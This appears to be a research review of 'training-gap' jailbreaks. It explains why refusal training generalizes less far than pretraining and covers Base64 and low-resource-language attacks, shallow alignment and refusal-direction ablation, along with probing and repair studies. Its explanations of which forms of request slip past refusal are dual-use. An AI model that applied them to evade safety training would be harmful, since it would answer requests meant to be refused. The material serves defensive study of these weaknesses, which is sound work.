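# Training-gap jailbreaks: attacks on what safety training leaves uncovered, and how far they depend on the model

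## What is a training-gap jailbreak?

A training-gap jailbreak gets a language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The user keeps the request but changes its form, for instance by translating it into a language with little written material online or writing it in a simple code. The attack works if the model understands the new form but never learned to refuse requests written in it. Such forms exist because a model learns language from an enormous body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples.

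### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most of what it can do comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers cut off a passage of text and train the model to predict the next token, repeating this across a vast corpus. The corpus can be so large and varied because nobody has to label the text first. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) lists websites, books, Reddit discussions, multilingual text and program code among the usual sources.

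At this point the model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce a list of similar questions. Instruction tuning trains it to answer instead. People write good replies to a range of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People compare several replies to the same prompt and mark the best one, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

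Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches refusal, and it uses the same techniques. Developers add harmful requests paired with refusals to the supervised examples, and in the comparisons people prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Peláez-González and colleagues report that at Anthropic, which makes Claude, some crowdworkers picked the most helpful replies while others tried to provoke harmful ones and ranked the results. All of this takes human labour, which limits how much data there is. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the raw internet data used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, as large in quantity and low in quality, and the ideal answers and human comparisons as small in quantity and high in quality.

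Safety training makes a model likely to refuse certain kinds of request. The model contains no code that checks requests against a list of forbidden subjects, so whether it refuses a new request depends on how far the learned pattern generalizes. Many companies also run separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, but a training gap is a weakness in the model's own refusals, regardless of any filters.

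### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack in terms of a prompt P, which requests something that developers trained the model to avoid, and P′, a modified version that the attacker submits instead. The attack succeeds if the model responds to P′ with an on-topic answer to P, and fails if the model refuses. A third label, "unclear", covered replies that showed no understanding of P′ or went off topic. The researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy, so a success means that the model failed to refuse, but does not prove that anyone learned anything dangerous.

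NIST classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's user. They differ from indirect prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the system later processes.

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, write it as

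ASR = c / n

where n is the number of harmful questions in the test and c is the number for which the attack got a harmful answer. An attack that gets 15 questions out of 60 answered has a success rate of 25%.

That number can mislead on its own, because models answer some harmful requests without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested eight open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then transformed by known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. So jailbreaks still work in late 2026, and they added about seven and a half percentage points on these models. The average covers many kinds of attack, with role-play, templates and wrappers among the most effective, so it is not a figure for training gaps specifically.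 It is also rough, because the automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

In those results, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including real robustness, refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak, and failure to interpret the transformed request. If a model failed to interpret the request, its harmless output isn't evidence that its safety training worked.

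### Two causes of failure

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and most later work starts from them.

They call one **competing objectives**. A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims usually agree. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and adds that the reply must open with a certain cheerful sentence. Instruction tuning makes the model likely to write the sentence, and pretraining then makes it likely to continue with the recipe, since hardly any text opens with enthusiasm and then declines to continue. When the request is one the model would ordinarily refuse, the same two tendencies make it less likely to refuse. To test this account, Wei and colleagues replaced the cheerful opening with a bare "Hello!", and the effect on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, almost disappeared. *Generalization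 Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which the user strengthens the model's tendency to help by presenting a request as being for education or research.

In these cases the request stands in plain English, in full view. Safety training covers it, and something else outweighs the safety training.

The other cause is **mismatched generalization**. Pretraining data is larger and more varied than safety-training data, so a model gains abilities that its safety training did not cover. When a prompt relies on those abilities, the model can follow the instruction but has not learned to refuse it.

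The standard illustration is Base64, a common way of writing computer data with 64 ordinary characters: the capital and small letters, the digits, and two symbols. Email attachments travel in it. It is not a secret code, since it has no key and anyone can reverse it. The method takes three bytes at a time, which in plain English means three characters, treats them as a string of 24 bits, cuts the string into four groups of six, and looks each group up in a fixed table. "Wha" becomes "V2hh". The whole question "What is the capital of France?" becomes:

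`V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/`

Most people can't read the line above, but a large enough model can decode it and answer "Paris". Pretraining data from the internet contains a good deal of Base64, so the model learns the code without being deliberately taught it. Its refusal examples, however, were probably all in ordinary prose. The model can therefore decode a harmful request in Base64 but hasn't been trained to refuse anything that looks like it.

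Wei and colleagues put this cautiously ("likely", "plausible") because they could not see what OpenAI or Anthropic had trained on. Their best evidence is a comparison between two OpenAI models. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand requests written in Base64, even harmless ones. GPT-4 could, and it answered some harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English, so the weakness appeared along with the ability. The comparison shows the mechanism clearly, but these are models from 2023, and it does not show how a current model treats encoded text.

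The two causes are not firmly established. Wei and colleagues called them hypotheses and said that, with proprietary models, they could confirm them only indirectly. Xu and colleagues wrote a year later that the mechanisms were still debated, and in 2025 Peláez-González and colleagues still considered them insufficiently understood. Researchers nevertheless continue to use both explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* restates them and traces the mismatch partly to overfitting: with limited data, safety training tends to fit the patterns of its own examples, so an unfamiliar attack gets past it.

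Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness. Safety training covers the kind of request in question but with too few examples, so a small change such as a typo or a string of meaningless characters can get the model to answer. This differs in degree from mismatched generalization, where the examples are missing altogether, and outsiders who cannot inspect the training data often cannot tell the two apart.

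### The name and its loose borders

The term "training gaps" comes from Xu and colleagues, who sort jailbreak attacks into three categories. *Generative* attacks have no fixed wording. An algorithm or another language model produces the prompt, often by trying a version, scoring it and revising it. *Template* attacks use a text prepared in advance, such as a role-play scene with a slot for the request. *Training gaps* attacks exploit places where safety training left too little protection.

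Under that last heading, Xu and colleagues list three studies from 2023. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* and *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* both concern languages with little text available for training. *Cognitive Overload* concerns overloaded reasoning, which Xu and colleagues describe as exploiting the model's ability to make inferences. They tested none of the three. All nine attacks in their experiment are generative or template attacks, so their claims about the training-gap category, including that it is the most specific to a single model, rest on argument, not measurement.

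Xu and colleagues classify all of *Jailbroken* under templates, as a collection of 29 types "including encoding techniques such as base64". But base64 ought to be in the training-gap category with low-resource languages, because it is the textbook example of mismatched generalization, which is what that category's name describes.

This is mostly a consequence of how the scheme works. Two of its categories describe how the attacker gets the prompt, and one describes why the prompt succeeds, so an attack can easily fit both descriptions. Base64 resembles a template because it is a fixed recipe that applies to any request, but it also succeeds, if Wei and colleagues are right, because refusal training did not reach encoded text. Translation is just as reusable, yet it is classed as a training-gap attack. Generative attacks can overlap with the training-gap category too. Xu and colleagues remark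 that *Why Do Universal Adversarial Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2023), an analysis of machine-found suffixes, fits the idea of regions that safety training does not fully cover.

Peláez-González and colleagues instead classify attacks by the weakness they exploit, which moves several attacks to different categories. Attacks that use low-resource languages and attacks that use ciphers now both fall under mismatched generalization. So do attacks that change the model's sampling settings, such as how many candidate tokens it can choose from. Xu and colleagues had classified these as templates, although they need no special text.

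Some attacks are hard to sort by cause. Peláez-González and colleagues call it mismatched generalization when an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply directly, but Wei and colleagues call it competing objectives when the attacker asks the model to begin with those words. The two attacks are similar, and one could argue for either label. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to a single category based on its dominant mechanism. This keeps the counting consistent, but someone still has to judge which mechanism dominates.

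Even so, cause is the better basis for a definition, because a developer would have to repair the cause. A **training gap** is the set of inputs that a model can understand and answer but on which its learned refusal does not reliably activate. A **training-gap jailbreak** is a jailbreak that works by moving a request into that set, regardless of how the prompt looks or whether a person, a template or an algorithm produced it. Successful role-play in ordinary English does not necessarily qualify, because it usually works by setting one aim of training against another.

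The definition has two parts, and each needs its own test. The first test is a harmless question in the unusual form. A model that answers the encoded question about France with "Paris" shows that it can decode Base64. The second test puts harmful requests both plainly and in the unusual form, to see whether refusal carries over. Wei and colleagues included a harmless control prompt with each of their attacks for a similar reason. A model that fails the harmless question has no gap there, but its results may look safe only because it can't read the form. A successor that learns to read it may have a gap. By these tests, Base64 was a training gap for GPT-4 in 2023 but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

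## Why does safety training cover less than pretraining?

Mismatches like the one that Base64 exposed in GPT-4 arise because developers have far less refusal data than pretraining data, and most of the refusal data comes in a few forms. They also arise because training on this data makes harmful answers less likely without deleting the knowledge behind them.

### How much less data

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders cannot compare how much was used for pretraining and for safety training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2, a family of models for which this comparison is possible because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the full training data along with the weights.

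OLMo 2's pretraining corpus holds 3.90 trillion tokens in 3.08 billion documents, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The supervised fine-tuning set, a version of the open Tülu 3 collection, has 866,138 examples, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) estimates that Tülu 3 holds 0.652 billion tokens and that OLMo 2's preference data (pairs of better and worse replies) holds another 0.528 billion. On those figures, pretraining used about 3,300 times as much text as the two later sets together. The ratio is rough because the estimate assumes four characters per token.

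Most of that later data is unrelated to refusal. No source in OLMo 2's preference data is labeled as safety data, although 14,534 pairs reuse a safety prompt from the fine-tuning set word for word. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which adapts open models to a West African language, lists 26,706 safety pairs in its preference data, about a tenth of the total.

The ratio of pretraining data to later training data has shrunk in newer models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for Ai2's Olmo 3 and 45 billion for everything after the base model, or about 130 to 1. For SmolLM3, another open model, the figures are 8 trillion and 37.5 billion. The stages have also become less distinct. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, of which 1.1 billion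 come from Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples. But the later data covers many things besides refusal (SmolLM3's includes synthetic maths questions), so we can't infer from a smaller ratio how many kinds of harmful request a model has learned to refuse.

### Plain requests, mostly in English

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) contained only English. The survey shows what material is available, but not what any one model was trained on, because a developer can translate a dataset or combine several.

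The requests in safety training data are also alike in form. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on safety training in many languages, reports that its safety data would have paired short task requests ("Write...", "Explain...") almost only with refusals. A model trained on such data could learn to refuse short commands in general, which is over-refusal. The researchers therefore added harmless requests with the same openings, and kept sensitive wording where it sounded natural. A model that learned to refuse requests based on their form would presumably also be less likely to refuse a harmful request when it is put in a different form.

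Some refusal data includes disguised requests as well as plain ones. WildJailbreak, which *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes, contains about 262,000 prompt-response pairs. The prompts include direct harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless requests that resemble both. WildJailbreak's makers mined real conversations between users and chatbots, found about 5,700 clusters of jailbreak tactics, and combined them into new prompts. The Wolof project took 11,198 training pairs from WildJailbreak for its preference data. But a collection made this way starts from what users had already tried, so it may contain no refusals of requests in an encoding that nobody in those conversations had used.

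### Less likely, but still there

The harmful knowledge comes from pretraining. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, cite Meta's estimate that about 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's pretraining corpus were harmful. They consider this far too low, because Meta's method scores a document by averaging over its lines, and dangerous instructions can consist mostly of lines that look harmless.

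Safety training does not go back and take those documents out. Su and colleagues trace part of the problem to the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. Developers include it so that the model does not drift into something useless, such as declining every request. The best solution has a known form:

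p\*(e | x) = p_ref(e | x) × exp(r(x, e) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, e a response, r its reward, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential is never zero, so the new model can still produce any response the reference model could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model answers a certain request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and that refusing earns a reward 7β higher than answering. The odds change from 9 to 1 in favor of answering to about 122 to 1 in favor of refusing, so the new model still answers about 0.8% of the time.

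A language model gives practically every string of tokens some probability above zero, and a tiny probability may never matter. The bigger problem is that developers compute the reward only on the prompts in their training set. If a form of request is absent from that set, they have to hope that the shift in probabilities carries over to it.

To test their diagnosis, Su and colleagues changed the penalty for harmful prompts so that it compared the new model with a reference model that received the same prompt plus a sentence asking for a safe response. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 42.00% to 36.95%, averaged over plain requests and ten attacks. With a differently worded sentence, it fell only to 41.90%. The penalty may therefore play some part, but most of the attacks that worked before still worked.

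Several kinds of experiment support the broader claim that later training changes behaviour more readily than knowledge. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that this evidence comes from selected models and settings and does not establish that later training affects only style.

### The gap as a set

One can now state the definition from the previous section more exactly. Treat an input as a form that can carry any request, such as plain English or Base64. Let U be the set of inputs that the model understands, and R the set on which its refusal fires when the intent is harmful. The training gap is the part of U outside R:

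G = U \ R

A model refuses with some probability, so R needs a threshold. A tester who requires the model to refuse 99% of harmful requests in a given form will find a larger gap than one who requires 90%. The test for R should also use the form alone, with no role-play or added instruction that pushes the model to answer. Otherwise every successful jailbreak would count as part of G, including those that work by competing objectives.

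R can extend beyond U. For example, a model might refuse anything that looks like code it can't read. That protects it while it can't read the code, but it also means refusing harmless requests. As a model improves, U grows, and G grows too unless R expands to cover what U gains.

### Three factors

Whether a model in the gap does any harm also depends on what it answers. For a harmful request in a given form, the chain rule of probability gives

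P(harmful, correct answer) = P(understood) × P(answered, given understood) × P(correct, given both)

This is an identity, provided that a correct answer counts only if the model understood the request and answered it. It explains nothing by itself, but it separates the effects of capability and safety training, which a plain success rate combines. A more capable model understands more forms of request, which raises the first factor, and knows more, which raises the third. Safety training is supposed to lower the second.

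In an invented example, a weaker model understands 20% of encoded harmful requests, answers 90% of those it understands, and gets 30% of those answers right, so it gives correct harmful answers to 5.4% of all the requests. A stronger model understands 95%, answers only 50% of those, and gets 80% of its answers right, for a total of 38%. The stronger model's harmful output is about seven times as high, even though it refuses a much larger share of the requests it understands.

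Wei and colleagues made a similar argument in words. They expected mismatched generalization to get worse as models grow unless developers extend safety training to broader domains, and they called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their experiments did not grade the answers, so they measured only the product of the first two factors.

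The second factor may also depend on capability, although the argument treats it as independent. A model that understands more languages may also refuse harmful requests in more of them. Wei and colleagues noted that developers had claimed exactly this for safety training, but they took the success of Base64 as a reason not to rely on it too far from the training examples. Researchers have to measure how well refusals extend to each form of input.

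### The first few tokens

Safety training falls short on parts of the answer as well as on some inputs. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Further in, the trained model's predictions stay close to those of the base model (the model after pretraining alone). This is usually called shallow alignment, and it is the starting point for *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a paper by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

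Bach and colleagues measured how much the chat model differs from its base model by computing the KL divergence between them at each position in the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the divergence on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within the first twenty tokens. It doesn't reflect safety training alone, because the chat model has also had instruction tuning. Many of the tokens that the base model still favoured were line breaks, brackets and other formatting.

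Why does the training stop so early? Bach and colleagues point to the gradient, the quantity that determines how much each training example changes the model's weights. The model learns an answer one token at a time, each prediction depending on the tokens before it, and the training loss adds up the errors:

L = − Σ log P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

Early tokens influence every later prediction, so many terms of the training loss affect the weights that produce them, whereas a late token contributes only its own term. Late tokens also depend on a longer context, which, on this account, weakens the training signal further.

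*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern differently, from a model's tendency to continue consistently with what it has already written. Intuitively, once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but I can't", even the base model is likely to complete the refusal. That leaves little to learn at later positions, so the gradient there is small. The derivation covers updates that start from the base model, and the small-gradient result does not depend on the alignment objective. The two explanations are compatible, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

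Bach and colleagues also tested whether the leftover preferences matter. As Llama 3.1 8B generated text, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. An attack that supplies the first four tokens of the reply then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%. Eight of nine ordinary benchmarks changed by 1.2 points or less, and the ninth fell by 4.7. This is good evidence that the later tokens are a weakness in that model. It does not test the gradient explanation, because the intervention would work whatever the cause of the weakness.

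Shallow alignment means that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. If a request in an unfamiliar form doesn't make a refusal likely there, the model has had little training to return to one later in the answer. The model may or may not have internally recognized the harm by then.

Researchers still commonly assume that safety training is shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats this as known and builds on it by training the model to open with an explicit assessment and decision instead of a stock refusal. But safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data. High divergence shows that the later tokens changed, but it doesn't by itself show that attacks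 fail.

### Can anyone rule jailbreaks out?

Su and colleagues go further and argue that no amount of this kind of training can exclude jailbreaks. Their theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", depends heavily on its assumptions.

They split a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know about, and a query, which is the wording around it. In "Tell me how to make a cake", the cake tutorial is the concept and "Tell me how to" the query. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. Su and colleagues then assume the following:

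- The concept alone determines which answers are possible. The query only changes how likely each one is.
- After safety training, the model still gives sensible answers, and the harmful ones remain among those it can produce.
- The attacker can find queries that shift the model's probabilities by up to some distance ε towards harmful answers.

Suppose a concept has n possible answers, h of them harmful. The model's behaviour on a prompt is a list of n probabilities, which one can picture as a point in a many-sided space. Su and colleagues call part of that space the harmful zone, where the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. A jailbreak is a query that moves the model into this zone. The theorem puts the probability that the attacker succeeds at no less than

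1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

where a ≈ (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p)), and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1. The term in Φ reflects the size of the harmful zone together with everything within the attacker's reach. With 1,001 possible answers, 151 of them harmful, and p at 10%, a is about 5.3, and the region outside the harmful zone takes up less than a millionth of the space. Su and colleagues connect this to the shortage of data: the corpus supplies a great many harmful answers, and people can write only so many safe ones.

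But the small volume of the safe region doesn't mean that a trained model is unlikely to be in it. The factor γ measures how densely training concentrates models in the region that the attacker can't reach, compared with scattering them evenly over the whole space. A well-trained model may put 99.9% of its probability on a handful of refusals, which places it in that small region. If training reliably produces such models, γ becomes very large and the formula's lower bound on the attacker's probability of success falls to zero or less, which guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the result holds as long as training has not concentrated the model "in an extremely safe area". Safety training is meant to put the model there, so the theorem assumes much of what one would want to find out.

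The third assumption, that the attacker can push the model towards harm, is nearly as strong. It doesn't specify how large ε is for real prompts, which is the main empirical question for a training gap. Translating or encoding a prompt also changes the words of the concept itself, so these attacks fit the framework only if "concept" refers to the meaning rather than the text.

Two details weaken the conclusion further. The probability is over the models that training could produce, so the theorem does not establish that any particular model has a jailbreak. Also, p is meant to be small; at 10%, a model that refuses nine times out of ten counts as jailbroken, because an attacker who keeps asking will get an answer after about ten tries.

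If a model can still produce harmful answers, and training does not make them extremely unlikely for every wording of a request, an attacker with enough freedom will probably find a wording that works. This claim is plausible and fits the record of jailbreaks so far, but it is not an impossibility proof.

### Refusal in a very small model

It is hard to rerun a large model's pretraining to see how it affects refusal. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) reran pretraining with two-layer networks instead. Each network had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. It had to infer which one from four solved examples, then apply the rule to a fifth string.

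Half the networks had balanced pretraining, with equal amounts of both tasks throughout. The others had imbalanced pretraining, which began with 90% copy-last and moved gradually to an even split. All 100 networks with imbalanced pretraining learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 with balanced pretraining. Starting with mostly copy-first instead gave similar results.

Bruijns and colleagues then taught the successful networks to refuse one task. They replaced its correct answers with a refusal symbol and mixed in 10% of examples from the other task so the networks would not forget it. Both groups learned the refusal. The networks with imbalanced pretraining kept doing the other task, while those with balanced pretraining began to refuse it too, especially early in the refusal training.

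The cause seems to be how the networks learned the two tasks during pretraining. In the balanced networks, disabling the second layer's attention (the part that moves information between positions) cut accuracy to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last, so both tasks relied on it. In the imbalanced networks, accuracy fell to 2.06% on copy-first but stayed at 99.1% on copy-last. Refusal training then reused the existing mechanisms, so when two tasks shared one, refusal of one task extended to the other.

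Bruijns and colleagues studied over-refusal in this experiment and ran no jailbreaks. They also say it is not yet clear how far the effect extends to larger models. Still, both groups had the same refusal data, and how far refusal spread depended on pretraining. This spillover is a nuisance when the second task is harmless, but a developer wants it when the second "task" is the same harmful request in Base64. Cleanly separated skills could therefore leave a wider gap in safety training, though the experiment did not test this.

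Their other experiment comes closer to a jailbreak. Slightly larger networks learned to write short personal profiles from examples, some of which broke rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder". For one group, a steady 40% of the examples broke the rules. For the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same total amount of rule-breaking. Both groups then trained only on profiles that kept the rules. When they wrote freely, both almost stopped breaking the rules, with no difference between them. When the researchers used prompts designed to trigger a single rule, the networks trained on the steady mixture broke the rules noticeably more often.

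## Does the model fail to see the harm, or see it and answer anyway?

Suppose a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would refuse in English. Two different failures could produce this reply, and mismatched generalization is compatible with both. On the *hidden-harm* hypothesis, the unfamiliar form obscures the meaning, so the model represents the request like a harmless one. On the *untriggered-refusal* hypothesis, the model does represent the request as harmful, but this doesn't trigger a refusal.

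To tell these two explanations apart, researchers have to look inside the model. For each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses them to predict something about the text, in this case whether the request is harmful. If the request's form hides the harm from the model, a probe should do little better than guessing. If the model represents the harm without acting on it, a probe should still work on requests the model answers. Researchers usually measure a probe's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

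In an important intermediate case, the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones but scores the harmful ones too low to refuse them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever the harm score exceeds 5. In English, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 1. In another language, they score about 4 and −3. The AUC is perfect in both languages, but the model refuses nothing in the second.

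### The refusal direction

Most of this work builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues. They averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones, and took the difference:

r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

This difference, r, is a direction in activation space, and projecting a prompt's activation onto it gives a score. Arditi and colleagues found that models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the component along r was removed, and refused harmless ones when r was added, which is why r is called the "refusal direction".

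That work was in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the prompts into 13 other languages and found that the English direction worked in those too. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. Removing any of them raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more across the languages where the models normally refuse.

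Translated requests still get through even if languages share a refusal direction. To explain this, Wang and colleagues favour a mild version of hidden harm, in which harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tight, well-separated clusters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But it doesn't match compliance rates very well. The score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, although the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to compact clusters that are still poorly separated. That is possible, but it makes the score weak evidence for their account.

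### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

The direction r is also ambiguous. Models usually refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect the harm, the coming refusal, or both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two token positions in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first was the last token of the user's request. The second was the last token of the chat template, which adds markers after the request to end the user's turn. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the first position resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but at the second they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The first position therefore seems to carry mainly information about harmfulness, and the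 second mainly the decision to refuse.

An intervention supports this reading. The researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". The right answer for a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, is "No". Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations can make a model refuse an ordinary request. But adding the harmfulness direction also changed the model's assessment of the request to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

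A model can represent harm and answer anyway. In some jailbreaks that used machine-found suffixes or ready-made templates, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal itself. When the researchers fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful requests paired with answers, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly moved. None of their three attack types was a translation, an encoding or a change of tense, so these results don't show that the same pattern explains training-gap jailbreaks.

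### The case for untriggered refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines this question for low-resource languages. The study tested three open models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. Ten languages had more than 1% each, seven had between 0.1% and 1%, and six (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) had less than 0.1%. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, all machine-translated.

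On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource group. They refused only about 10% of harmless requests even in the low-resource group, so they still treated the two kinds of request differently. GPT-4o mini, which judged the replies, agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a 600-reply sample but erred towards labelling replies as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower.

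The researchers then computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusal in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 7B and below 15% in the other two models, which shows the direction affects refusal. They used the same direction, unchanged, to score prompts in the other languages. Most AUCs were above 0.85, and even the weakest were far above chance. Some of the model-language pairs with the highest AUCs had low refusal rates.

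This is close to the intermediate case described earlier. In the low-resource languages, harmful prompts still scored above harmless ones, but their scores had shifted down. Adding the direction to the activations restored refusal in many cases, and lower-resource languages needed more of it.

Aziz and colleagues used this to build a repair that works without changing the model's weights. A small classifier, trained on activations from the high-resource languages, judges whether a prompt is harmful. The system adds the harmfulness direction if the classifier judges the prompt harmful and removes it otherwise. The table gives the results for the low-resource languages. Selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points.

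| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource | Selectivity, no repair | Repair from high-resource data only | Repair with 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The 64 examples per language, half of them harmful, mainly reset the classifier's threshold. With them, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Llama got worse without target-language examples, so the threshold doesn't carry over from high-resource languages in every model.

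About a third of harmful requests still got an answer. In Gemma, 93.7% of these failures were prompts that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 67.8% were prompts that the classifier had flagged but the model did not refuse, even with the direction added. Llama's failures were evenly split between the two kinds. The second kind was most extreme for Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but more than half of all harmful prompts were flagged, received the added direction and still got an answer. Perhaps the amount added was too small, since the researchers set it from high-resource scores and did not tune it for each language. If the amount was large enough, a low score can't fully explain why the model answered.

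The paper concludes, more cautiously than its title suggests, that a complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many of these failures. This leaves room for weak or distorted information. The conclusion is a little less secure because the harmless prompts are everyday instructions from a general dataset called Alpaca, so they differ from the harmful ones in subject as well as in harm. A model that can tell an Amharic question about weapons from one about cooking would give a high AUC whether or not it represented the weapons question as harmful. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on two benchmarks with human-written or human-translated harmful prompts. The best Gemma versions reached balanced accuracies of 0.93 and 0.90, but the harmless prompts still came from Alpaca.

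The other difficulty is that Aziz and colleagues read the activations at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly the refusal signal. What Aziz and colleagues call harmfulness may therefore partly be a refusal signal too weak to produce a refusal. Even a weak refusal signal would be evidence against the idea that the model treats these prompts as harmless.

### Where the signal fades

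Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, controlled for subject matter by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless version. They wrote these versions with a language model's help, replacing only the harmful phrase and keeping the sentence structure and length. They translated the pairs into 18 languages in four resource tiers and trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

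In the top three tiers, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. The models' refusals began to break down in the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), so a probe could often detect harm that did not lead to a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues call this "subthreshold activation", meaning that the activation's projection onto the refusal direction is positive but too small to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, in the lowest tier, the AUC approached chance in the late layers of all three models, even though these probes were trained on the language itself and did not use a direction taken from English.

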